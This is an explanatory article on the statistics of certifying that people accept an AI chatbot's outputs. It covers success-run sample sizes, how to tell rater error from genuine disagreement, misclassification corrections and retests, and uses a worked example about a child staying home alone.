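# Telling genuine disagreement from rater error when certifying that people accept an AI system's outputs

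## What does an acceptance certificate claim, and what can a rejection mean?

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the systems' outputs, and researchers use these verdicts to train or test the systems. An acceptance certificate is a statistical claim, based on such verdicts, that at least a stated share of a population accepts a system's outputs. The procedure that issues the certificate has a bounded chance of passing a system that falls short of that share.

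The arithmetic behind an acceptance certificate comes from industrial quality control, where an inspector tests a sample of parts to vouch for the whole batch. A bolt that fails the gauge is nearly always defective, but a person who presses "reject" may object to the output or may have pressed the wrong button, and the data look the same in both cases.

### The terms of the claim

Suppose a parent in England asks a chatbot whether her ten-year-old can stay home alone for an hour after school. The chatbot replies that English law sets no minimum age but makes it an offence to leave a child at risk, that many ten-year-olds can manage an hour, and that she should first agree with the child on a number to ring and a neighbour to go to. Raters read the exchange and accept or reject the reply.

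The certifier must first choose a population. All adults in England, parents of young children and users of this chatbot might judge the reply differently, so a sample from one of these groups supports no claim about the others. A person's settled judgement is the verdict they would give after reading the output carefully and understanding the question. Let s(i, x) be 1 if person i's settled judgement on output x is to accept and 0 if it is to reject. The acceptance rate a(x) is the average of s(i, x) over everyone in the population, which is the share whose settled judgement is to accept x.

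A system produces many outputs, so a claim about the system must also specify which outputs it covers, such as all the chatbot's replies to parenting questions in a given month. Each reply has its own acceptance rate. An acceptance quantile is a cut-off in the distribution of these rates. If the 10% quantile is 0.8, about 90% of outputs have an acceptance rate of at least 0.8. An average would hide too much, because it can be 0.9 even when one reply in ten is accepted by nobody.

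An acceptance quantile expresses only a claim about outputs, such as "90% of outputs are accepted by at least 80% of people". This is easy to confuse with a claim about people, "90% of people accept at least 80% of outputs", but either can hold without the other. Suppose 100 people each judge the same 100 outputs. If 80 people accept everything and the other 20 reject everything, every output is accepted by 80% of people, so the claim about outputs holds. The claim about people fails, because a fifth of them accept nothing. If instead everyone accepts the same 80 outputs and rejects the other 20, the claim about people holds and the claim about outputs fails. The overall acceptance rate is 80% in both cases, but the systems need different repairs, because the first gives a fifth of people nothing they accept, while the second gives everyone a bad answer a fifth of the time.

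### The 59-person test

The simplest certificate concerns a single output. The certifier draws 59 people at random from the population, shows each of them the reply about the ten-year-old, and issues the certificate only if all 59 accept. If the true acceptance rate is a and every recorded verdict is correct, the chance that all 59 accept is a to the power 59. This is about 0.048 when a = 0.95, and smaller when a is lower. A reply that fewer than 95% of people accept therefore passes less than 5% of the time, so 59 acceptances support the claim "at least 95% accept" at 95% confidence. With 58 people, the chance at a = 0.95 would be about 0.051, just above the 5% limit.

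Quality engineers call this rule the success run theorem. Jose (2023) gives it as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the sample size, C the confidence level and R the share of the population that conforms. It requires a sample of 22 for 90% confidence that at least 90% of the population conforms, and 14 for 95% confidence that at least 80% of people accept. The confidence level bounds how often the procedure passes a reply that falls short, but it does not give the probability that a particular reply is acceptable.

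A reply that 99% of people accept still fails the test about 45% of the time, because a single rejection is enough to fail it, whether that rejection is sincere or mistaken. To allow one rejection at the same threshold and confidence, a certifier has to sample 93 people.

Similar arithmetic applies across outputs. If 29 randomly drawn replies all have acceptance rates of at least 0.8, the certifier can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of replies reach 0.8. But the certifier has to estimate each acceptance rate from a panel of raters, which adds a second source of chance error. The verdicts those raters record may also differ from the settled judgements that the definition requires.

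### Behind one rejection

Suppose 58 of the 59 raters accept the reply about the ten-year-old and one rejects it. She may have meant to accept it and hit the wrong button, or she may have skimmed the reply or never read it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, lists low-quality labels from raters who want to maximise their pay among the known sources of inconsistency.

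*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a probable case of careless reading. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training chatbots on people's ratings.) A chatbot's reply only repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the same rater scored it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, on a 100-point scale. The researchers take the 47 as a sign that the rater had not read the reply carefully.

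A careful reader can still answer the wrong question. Our dissenter may think "reject" means the child should not stay home alone, when she was asked to judge the chatbot's reply, which she might think is good.

Sometimes raters disagree because the instructions are poorly written. If the screen shows only "Is this reply acceptable?", one rater will check the law and another will ask whether the tone suits a worried parent. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues note that some raters may take "helpful" to mean informative and others emotionally supportive. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so consistency checks will not expose the problem. Neither reading seems to be a rater's mistake. A person may have a settled judgement for each sense of the question, so the certifier needs to rewrite the question.

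Some people have no settled view to record. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers at one time correlated only weakly with their answers at another. He inferred that many respondents had no stable attitude and answered anyway. Similarly, one rater in the chatbot data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A rater who has never thought about children staying home alone might accept the reply on Monday and reject it on Thursday, and it is hard to say which verdict would be the error.

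Finally, the dissenter may genuinely disagree. She has read the reply and understands the task, but she thinks that ten is too young and that a chatbot should not encourage the idea, or she finds the reply too long. Disagreements over length are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of chatbot answers on which raters disagreed about which was better, in two datasets. Differences over length figured in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they classified, and unclear requests in about a fifth. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences.

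That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not measure rater error directly. The researchers assigned causes by reading the examples, and if a rater slipped on a pair of answers with very different lengths, they would take the slip for a preference for shorter answers. Their category "Errors" covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements, but the study does not support that figure.

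The 58 recorded acceptances are open to the same doubt, since some may hide objections. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It describes raters on paid platforms who give the answer they think the requester wants because they expect to lose money if they depart from the requester's instructions.

### Two attitudes to disagreement

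For decades, most projects that collected human labels treated a departure from the consensus as an error. Several people labelled an item, the majority vote became the "gold" label, and agreement between raters measured quality. This is defensible for questions with one right answer, where a lone dissenter has usually made a mistake. If raters make mistakes independently of one another, a majority vote also removes most of those mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that even simple tasks produce some disagreement through inattention, unclear guidelines and administrators' mistakes, and that project staff can generally resolve it by correcting the labels or improving the method. It uses the word "signal" only for tasks on which raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience.

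*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is the best-known attack on the older practice. Aroyo and Welty had asked people to name the medical relation between two highlighted terms in a sentence. For one sentence, about gadolinium agents and a disease seen in kidney patients, some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings looked reasonable, and most experts could not distinguish the two relations either. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can reveal a vague sentence or a badly drawn category, as well as a poor rater.

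They also found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because raters had to make choices they might not think valid. The same danger applies to certificates. If a rule counted any reply with correct legal information as acceptable, raters would agree more about the ten-year-old, but the certificate would reflect the rule more than what the public accepts.

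Plank (2022) gave this position its usual name, human label variation, in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. The term means plausible variation between labels, which can arise from an ambiguous item, an uncertain rater, genuine disagreement or several correct options. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. She treats errors, such as slips of attention, separately. She accepts a single truth for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to assuming one for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Xu and colleagues later went further and argued that datasets should preserve variation for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values.

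Neither attitude settles what a certifier should do with the one rejection in 59. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, observe that error and legitimate variation can occur together in the same labels. They also point out that the usual reasoning is circular, because researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Even Aroyo and Welty label a worker as low quality if that worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their worker metrics are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. In an acceptance study, though, the same rule could exclude someone with rare but sincere standards, which would raise the acceptance rate.

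The consensus standard fails for certificates because it hides the size of the minority, which the certifier wants to know. It treats the majority verdict as the truth and every other verdict as an error, so any output that most people accept has an acceptance rate of 100% once the errors are corrected.

### Settled judgement as the standard of error

The alternative is to compare each rater's recorded verdict with that rater's own settled judgement. Rater error is a difference between the two, and genuine disagreement is a difference between the settled judgements of different people about the same output. The slip, the skimmed reply and the misread task count as errors if they changed the rater's verdict. The view that ten is too young counts as a real rejection even if nobody else in the sample shares it.

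Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a close formal counterpart. They model the label Y that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y(i,j,t) ~ f( μ(j) + δ(i,j), β(j), ρ(i), σ(i,j,t) ).

Here μ(j) is the population's shared reading of the item, and δ(i,j) is rater i's stable departure from it. Their sum is the rater's "individual ground truth". The remaining terms affect how reliably the label expresses that truth: β(j) is the ambiguity of the item, ρ(i) a lasting tendency of the rater, and σ(i,j,t) a passing influence such as fatigue. In one of the paper's illustrations, two raters both regard sarcasm as offensive, but one of them regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss." She gives the same verdict every time, yet it is wrong by her own standard, so stability alone does not prove that a verdict is settled.

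*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the standard. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 500 pairs, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it no longer endorsed any of their own reasons for it. The annotators affirmed 88.57% of their own label-and-reason pairs.

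This study also exposes a weakness in the standard, because annotators could read each other's explanations by the second round. One item asked whether newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5, given a text that said the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator labelled this a contradiction but later withdrew the reason, although two of the three colleagues still found it sensible. The annotator may have spotted a mistake, or may have given up a defensible reading after seeing the other explanations. "On reflection" can mean after a second careful look or after a long discussion with others, and these may lead to different verdicts. The definition used here requires only careful reading and an understanding of the question, which keeps persuasion out as far as possible.

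Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that a rater who judges the same comment differently after a long interval may have changed beliefs. Both verdicts would then have been right when given, so a certificate needs a date. Some people may also have no settled view to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in many domains a preference does not exist until someone asks about it. A person who would accept the reply in three contexts out of four has at least a weak leaning, but scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting suggest not even that. The cautious course is to count people without a settled view as not accepting, and to say so in the certificate.

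The hardest case is an objection that rests on a false belief. Suppose a dissenter has understood the task and read the reply carefully, but rejects it because she is wrongly sure that English law forbids leaving a child under twelve alone. Her disagreement may well be what Zhang, Guo and colleagues call reducible, meaning that it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise and time, whereas differences of opinion remain. One could argue that her real view is the one she would hold if she knew the law.

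The argument has some force if the certificate is meant to show that people would endorse the system once informed. It has much less if the certificate is meant to predict how people will receive the reply, since most of them will read it with the beliefs they already have. Correcting raters' beliefs also gives whoever chooses the facts some control over the result, and knowledge can change which question a rater answers. In Aroyo and Welty's study, for example, medical experts marked a causal relation in a sentence that did not express one, because they knew the relation was true.

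For these reasons, the working standard counts her rejection as a settled objection, though a certifier with a different purpose could reasonably choose to brief the raters first. The same rule has to apply to acceptances. If the chatbot had misstated the law and most people failed to notice, their acceptances would count too, and the reply could be certified despite being wrong.

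## How far can rater error move the certified figure?

Suppose the certifier shows the reply about the ten-year-old to 1,000 randomly chosen people, and 860 accept it, for an observed acceptance rate of 86%. If some of the 1,000 verdicts are rater errors, the true rate could be well above or below 86%, depending on how often raters err and in which direction.

### The misclassification formula

Here, p is the acceptance rate of this one reply. The false rejection rate, a, is the chance that someone who accepts the reply is recorded as rejecting it. The false acceptance rate, b, is the chance that someone who rejects the reply is recorded as accepting it.

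Recorded acceptances come from two groups. A share p of the population accepts the reply, and a fraction 1 − a of these people record an acceptance. The remaining 1 − p reject it, and a fraction b of them record an acceptance by mistake. The observed acceptance rate, q, is the sum:

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Both error rates are averages, so the formula holds even if some raters are careful and others careless. Subtracting p from both sides gives the size and direction of the distortion:

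q − p = (1 − p)b − pa.

False acceptances raise the observed figure and false rejections lower it, each in proportion to the number of people who can make that error. If 95% of people actually accept a reply, a false rejection rate of 10% lowers the figure by 9.5 percentage points, while a false acceptance rate of 10% raises it by half a point.

The two effects cancel where p = b/(a + b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI systems that grade other systems' answers. In its example, a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The grader's scores are too high for any system with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for any system above that. If a and b are equal, the effects cancel at 50%, so errors lower the figure for every output that most people accept.

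Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who proposed it for screening tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study suggested that the test missed 5.9% of infections and gave a false alarm for 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for those rates lowers the prevalence to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

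### Where the correction fails

If a + b = 1, the denominator is zero. Someone who rejects the reply is then as likely to be recorded as accepting it as someone who does accept it, so the verdicts carry no information about p. When a + b is close to 1, the correction can still be computed but is of little use, because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any chance error in q. Error rates of 10% in each direction multiply the sampling error by 1.25, and rates of 40% multiply it by 5.

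The formula can also give an impossible answer. As long as a + b is below 1, the expected value of q lies between b (if nobody accepts) and 1 − a (if everybody does). If the observed rate falls outside those limits, p will be below 0 or above 1, which means that the assumed error rates are wrong or one of the samples is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in its corrections to the verdicts of an AI judge that checked recommendations against a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the two error rates was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

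*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a starker case. An AI judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction recovered none of them. An acceptance study would have the same problem if every rater on a panel accepted a reply, because the corrected rate would be 100% or more no matter how many objections the raters had hidden.

Error rates borrowed from an earlier study can mislead a certifier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used AI judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, 1 − a − b was about 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, so the judge's reliability depended heavily on which model's answers it was marking. In one of his case studies, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models put the worse one ahead, with apparent confidence. Human raters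 may be steadier than these judges, but they probably skim long replies more than short ones, so error rates measured on short replies could mislead a certifier about long ones.

### What an observed 86% can mean

If raters make no errors, the 860 acceptances imply a true rate of 0.86. If both error rates are 5%, the true rate is (0.86 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.90. If both are 10%, it is 0.95, and if both are 14%, it is 1.00, so all 140 rejections would be mistakes.

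If some raters press a button at random, we would expect equal error rates, because half of their presses will be wrong. A 5% error rate would then mean that 10% of raters press at random, and a 14% rate would mean that 28% do.

The study's data cannot determine which of these four values is correct. Each person gave one verdict on one reply, so the data give only one number, q, but the formula has three unknowns. A sample of a million people would estimate the 0.86 more precisely but would not help identify the correct value. The certifier needs other evidence about error, such as a second verdict from the same people.

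The identified range is the set of true rates compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. If the error rates are equal and below 50%, it runs from 0.86 to 1.00. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives this kind of bound and its mirror image, here 0 to 0.14, which applies if raters are wrong more often than right. A certifier can usually rule that out.

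That calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the two error rates are equal. Without it, the same 86% could come from a population in which everyone accepts the reply but 14% of the acceptances are recorded as rejections, or from one in which everyone rejects it but 86% of the rejections are recorded as acceptances. The second case is far-fetched, but it satisfies the condition that a + b is below 1, so that condition alone allows the true acceptance rate to be anything from 0 to 1. If the certifier can vouch that neither error rate exceeds 10%, the range shrinks to 0.84 to 0.96.

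Verdicts on other outputs can supply such limits. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, study survey answers that respondents may misreport, and derive bounds from anything that changes the true rate without changing the error rates. Suppose 10% of a large panel from the same population accept a terrible reply, and 97% of another accept an excellent one. The false acceptance rate cannot be above 10%, or more people would have appeared to accept the terrible reply. Similarly, the false rejection rate cannot be above 3%. The true rate for the reply about the ten-year-old then lies between 0.84 and 0.89. These bounds assume that raters are equally careful with all three replies, but a terrible reply may be easier to judge than a middling one.

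### Assuming too much error

Because the correction usually raises a high acceptance rate, a certifier who overestimates rater error can pass an output that should fail. Suppose the certificate requires a true acceptance rate of at least 90%, and the raters make no mistakes. An output that 86% of people accept should then fail. But if the certifier believes that both error rates are 10%, perhaps because an earlier panel was careless, they correct 86% to 95% and pass it.

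A large sample makes this worse. Under the assumed error rates, a true rate of 90% corresponds to an observed rate of 82%, so the certifier tests whether the observed rate is convincingly above 82%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a certification test on the same conversion but estimates the error rates from human labels. With 1,000 raters and a nominal 5% risk of a false pass, the reply needs about 840 acceptances to pass. A reply like this one, with an observed rate that averages 86%, would falsely pass about 97% of the time, despite the stated 5% risk.

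Underestimating rater error instead fails outputs that deserve to pass. This disadvantages the developer but does not produce a false certificate.

The most cautious estimate assumes the highest believable rate of false acceptance, which lowers the corrected figure, and takes every recorded rejection as sincere, since assuming false rejections would raise it. This is more cautious than assuming no error at all. If the false acceptance rate is 30%, an observed acceptance rate of 86% becomes a true rate of 80%.

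### Objections that never reach the data

Suppose that 80% of people accept a reply and all of them appear in the data as accepting, but so do half of the people who object. The observed acceptance rate is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, so the objection rate appears to be 10% when it is actually 20%.

A false acceptance rate of 50% is high, but people do conceal things at about that rate when they have a reason to. Mondal and Wang cite research in which the chance of misreporting food stamp participation ranged from 23% to 50% across American surveys. They suggest shame as one motive, and raters who fear for their pay have another.

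Carelessness alone seems to produce lower rates. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports an experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with 11,114 people who had signed up to answer surveys online. Pew asked four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented, 9% that they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on one of two rare icebreakers, and 10% that they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one question.

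If the false acceptance rate for the chatbot's reply were also 6% to 10%, a true acceptance rate of 80% would appear as 81% or 82%. That shift is small, but the comparison is loose because some of Pew's respondents probably said yes in the hope of qualifying for a better-paid survey, and a rater who has already been hired doesn't have that incentive.

Careless answers also lean towards approval. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) looked at seven questions about political figures and a health care law, chosen so that hardly anyone would sincerely favour all of them. About 2% of respondents answered all seven favourably, as did 4% of those from a crowdsourcing site. They were unusually likely to give irrelevant answers to open questions and to take the survey more than once. Only 1% answered all seven negatively, and their answers showed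 no other sign of bad quality. If careless raters of chatbot replies behave the same way, they will hide more objections than they invent.

Careless raters are hard to screen out. In Mercer's study, excluding people who failed the trap questions cut the share of respondents who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. But when Pew kept only respondents whom it could match to a voter register, that share rose to 12%. Nearly half of the sample had declined to give a name and address, and most of them appear to have been genuine respondents who valued their privacy.

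### The 59-person test with fallible raters

Suppose that everyone in the population accepts the reply, but 5% of their verdicts are false rejections. The data then look the same as if 5% of people sincerely rejected the reply, and in either case it passes the 59-person test only about 5% of the time.

The perfect reply often fails even at much lower error rates. It passes 30% of the time with 2% false rejections and 55% of the time with 1%. For it to pass 90% of the time, raters would have to wrongly reject it in fewer than two of every thousand verdicts. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found the same weakness in industrial tests that allow no defects, where inspection errors of 1% sharply reduced the chance of passing.

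False acceptances undermine the guarantee. If 95% of people accept a reply but half of the objectors are recorded as accepting it, the observed rate is 97.5%. The reply then has about a 22% chance of getting 59 acceptances in a row, so the certifier's risk of a false pass rises from 5% to 22%.

Unanimity rules suffer most from false rejections because one mistake decides the outcome. If rater i falsely rejects with probability a(i), and raters err independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

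1 − (1 − a(1)) × (1 − a(2)) × … × (1 − a(m)),

which grows with every rater added. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, use this formula in a made-up example about five inspectors of luxury clothing. In the middle of their three scenarios, the inspectors wrongly reject between 6% and 30% of sound garments. If all five must approve, a sound garment fails about 66% of the time. If three out of five are enough, it fails about 4% of the time. Their result assumes independent errors, and they acknowledge that inspectors who share a blind spot would break that assumption.

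A majority rule suits inspectors who all check the same fact, but in an acceptance certificate it would outvote real objections along with mistakes.

Allowing a few rejections is a better option, but it helps only when false rejections are rare. If 1% of verdicts are false rejections, the 93-person test, which allows one rejection, passes a universally accepted reply 76% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-person test. If 5% are false rejections, the observed acceptance rate equals the 95% threshold, and any test that limits the chance of passing at that threshold to 5% will fail the reply about 19 times out of 20.

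*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder approves. Its algorithm proposes mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one, and asks stakeholders to accept or reject each. It stops when it finds a mixture that everyone accepts or establishes that there is none. The algorithm treats every answer as correct. But if 50 stakeholders all favour a proposal and each has an independent 2% chance of rejecting it by mistake, there is about a 64% chance of at least one rejection. The algorithm could then report that no acceptable mixture exists even though all 50 favoured the first one it proposed.

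### Quantiles from small panels

Certificates that cover many outputs are also distorted by chance, even if raters never make a mistake. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 replies, each with a true acceptance rate of exactly 0.9, and ten people judge each reply. Every quantile of the true rates is then 0.9. But the number of acceptances out of ten will vary from reply to reply. About 349 replies will get ten acceptances, 387 will get nine, 194 will get eight and 70 will get seven or fewer. The 10% quantile of the observed shares is therefore 0.8, and the 75% quantile is 1.0.

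A certifier who took these shares at face value would report that about a third of the replies please everyone and would send 70 back for repair, although the 1,000 replies are equally good. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a similar example with coins. If someone flips many fair coins twice each, about a quarter will land heads both times and look as if they always land heads. The paper shows that the typical error in the distribution of raw shares shrinks with the square root of the number of observations per item, so halving it takes four times as many raters. With 100 raters per reply, the 10% quantile in the example rises to 0.86, still below 0.9. When there are many outputs, statistical methods can remove much of this spread.

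Sampling spread and rater error are easy to confuse because either can pull a low quantile down. Sampling spread leaves the average observed share at 0.9 but moves individual shares above and below it. Rater error changes the average and also brings the outputs' expected observed rates closer together, because it multiplies every difference between true rates by 1 − a − b. With errors of 10% in both directions (a = b = 0.1), two replies with true rates of 0.5 and 1.0 have expected observed rates of 0.5 and 0.9.

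For replies that all have a true rate of 0.9, the observed quantiles come out as follows:

| Raters per reply | False rejection and false acceptance rates | 10% quantile | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With ten raters and 5% errors, the 75% quantile happens to be correct because the spread raises it as much as the errors lower it. More raters would remove the spread but not the errors, so the 75% quantile would then be too low. The 10% quantile would rise from 0.7 to 0.86, but no number of raters would bring it to the correct value of 0.9.

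## What does asking the same person again reveal?

One verdict per person leaves the error rate unknown. Suppose the certifier runs a retest, in which the 1,000 people who judged the reply about the ten-year-old read it again two weeks later and give a second verdict. Anyone who accepts once and rejects once has made an error, provided that they have a settled judgement that didn't change between the two verdicts.

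### From contradictions to an error rate

Assume that everyone errs with the same probability e, whether they accept the reply or reject it, and that an error on one occasion makes an error on the other no more likely. People contradict themselves if they err only the first time, which has probability e(1 − e), or only the second time, which has the same probability. The share of people who contradict themselves, r, is therefore

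r = 2e(1 − e).

An error rate of 5% produces contradictions from 9.5% of people. Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, here 95%, which the certifier can discard if raters are right more often than wrong.

Suppose 95 of the 1,000 people contradict themselves. The error rate is then 5%, and the misclassification formula corrects the observed acceptance rate of 86% to a true rate of 90%. Chance variation in the 95 contradictions leaves the error rate between about 4% and 6%, which moves the corrected rate by about a point either way.

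A second rejection is also much better evidence of genuine disagreement than a first. Under these assumptions, 45 of the 140 people who reject the reply the first time do so by mistake. About 93 people reject it both times, and only two of them are mistaken.

### Why two askings are not enough

The two error rates may differ. Let a again be the false rejection rate, b the false acceptance rate and p the true acceptance rate. When asked twice, each person accepts twice, rejects twice or does one of each. The shares of people in these three groups add up to 100%, so they give only two independent numbers, which are too few to determine a, b and p.

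In the example, about 812 people accept twice, 93 reject twice and 95 switch. We would expect these numbers if 90% of people accept the reply and both error rates are 5%. But we would also expect them if only 79% accept it and those people never err, while those who object hide their objection 34% of the time, perhaps because they fear for their pay. If verdicts are better than chance, the data fit any true acceptance rate from 79% to 91%. This range is much narrower than the 0 to 100% that a single verdict allowed, but a certifier whose threshold is 85% still can't decide.

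A third asking sorts people into four groups, which supply three independent numbers for the three unknowns. The two explanations now predict different results for 1,000 people:

| True state of affairs | Accept 3 times | Accept twice | Accept once | Never accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accept; both error rates are 5% | 772 | 123 | 20 | 86 |
| 79% accept; 34% false acceptances, no false rejections | 796 | 48 | 94 | 61 |

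Slips by people who like the reply mostly produce one rejection among three verdicts, whereas hidden objections mostly produce one acceptance.

Having as many equations as unknowns does not prove that there is only one solution. That proof goes back to Blischke (1964), who, as *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) recounts, showed that a population of m groups, each with its own fixed chance of saying yes, requires at least 2m − 1 askings per person. With two groups, accepters and objectors, that means at least three. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the result to language models that classify the same item repeatedly. It points out that every solution has a mirror image in which the two groups swap names, and that requiring a + b to be below 1 rules this out.

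Asking the same person three times gives just enough information to make the estimates, with none left to check the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions may fail in several ways.

### Errors that repeat themselves

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people misread the question as asking whether the child should stay home alone. They like the chatbot's reply, but they press "reject" today and will press it again in two weeks. On a retest, their answers would look like 50 firm objections, and asking a third time would not reveal the misreading.

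Raters can also repeat an acceptance for bad reasons. A rater who presses "accept" on everything without reading will give the same answers on a retest, and the Pew studies found that careless survey respondents lean towards approval. These errors raise the certified figure, and the retest does not detect them.

The formula also underestimates error when a few raters make most of the mistakes. If 10% of people press a button at random and the rest never err, the average error rate is 5%. Only the random pressers contradict themselves, and they do so half the time, so the contradiction rate is 5%, compared with 9.5% if everyone erred 5% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 2.6%, about half the true rate.

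Memory has a similar effect. If half the raters remember their first verdict and repeat it, the contradiction rate falls from 9.5% to about 4.8%, the estimated error rate falls to 2.4%, and the corrected acceptance rate falls from 90% to 88%. For an output that most people accept, this mistake is cautious because it understates acceptance.

A longer gap between askings gives people more time to forget their first answer. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews retests in language technology research and identifies two studies that varied the gap. One compared intervals of a week, two weeks and a month on a task of matching words between translations, and raters were steadily less consistent as the interval grew. The other used intervals from a few minutes to a few days, and contradictions also increased with time. Either fading memory or changing opinions would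 explain both results, since a longer gap gives both more time to happen.

### Changed minds and unsettled views

Between the two askings, a rater may read a news story about an accident and turn against the reply. The formula counts her change of mind as an error, though she has made none. The direction of the switches offers a partial check. If the 95 people who switch do so by mistake, about half should move from acceptance to rejection and half the other way. If 80 of them moved towards rejection, opinion has probably shifted. The check would miss changes of mind that cancel each other out.

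Raters with no settled view cause more trouble. Suppose nobody slips, but 19% of people are so undecided that each of their verdicts is a coin toss, while 76.5% always accept and 4.5% always reject. Asking everyone twice then gives the same 812, 93 and 95 as before. A certifier who counts undecided people as not accepting should report 76.5%, but the retest formula gives 90%.

Asking a third time doesn't expose the problem, because a model with two error rates fits the data perfectly. It gives a true acceptance rate of 83%, with 2% false rejections and 25% false acceptances. Only a fourth asking would show that something was wrong, because 71 people would accept twice and reject twice, while the fitted model predicts 38. By Blischke's rule, a model with three groups needs five askings, and few raters will judge the same reply afresh five times.

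Asking the same people again, however many times, could not establish why 19% of them answer at random. They may be undecided, or they may have settled views but answer carelessly. The same data therefore support an acceptance rate of 76.5% if they are undecided, or 94% if they are careless and hold the same mix of views as everyone else. To find out which, the certifier can look at these people's verdicts on other outputs. A careless rater will probably contradict herself on easy cases too, while an undecided one should waver only on hard ones.

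Two studies used more intensive repetition, asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports experiments with 30 and 82 people, who answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some scenarios recurring in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six scenarios in every session and also twice within each session. The second design is more useful for a certifier because slips and indecision should produce contradictions within a session, whereas a lasting change of mind should appear mainly between sessions. But people may remember and repeat their earlier choices within a session, so the comparison is likely to exaggerate how much they changed their minds.

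### How often raters contradict themselves

Most annotation projects never measure how well raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it, more than half of them about machine translation. For 15 of the 56, they could not tell how long raters had waited before answering the same questions again. Most of the others repeated the questions within a single session, when raters best remember their earlier answers. None of the papers mentioned that a rater's contradictory answers might be valid or informative.

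Researchers still seem to use retests rarely. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects, and very few reported using retests. Most measured agreement between raters instead, partly because they felt that others would not take their data seriously without it. One was unsure what a retest was, guessed that it meant checking your own work, and said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another called it an easy way to check the quality of a rater. A third valued retests for subjective tasks because people's understanding of what they are rating changes as they work, which is another reason not to treat every contradiction as a slip. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but these accounts match the literature. There is no accepted standard for how long to wait before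 a retest.

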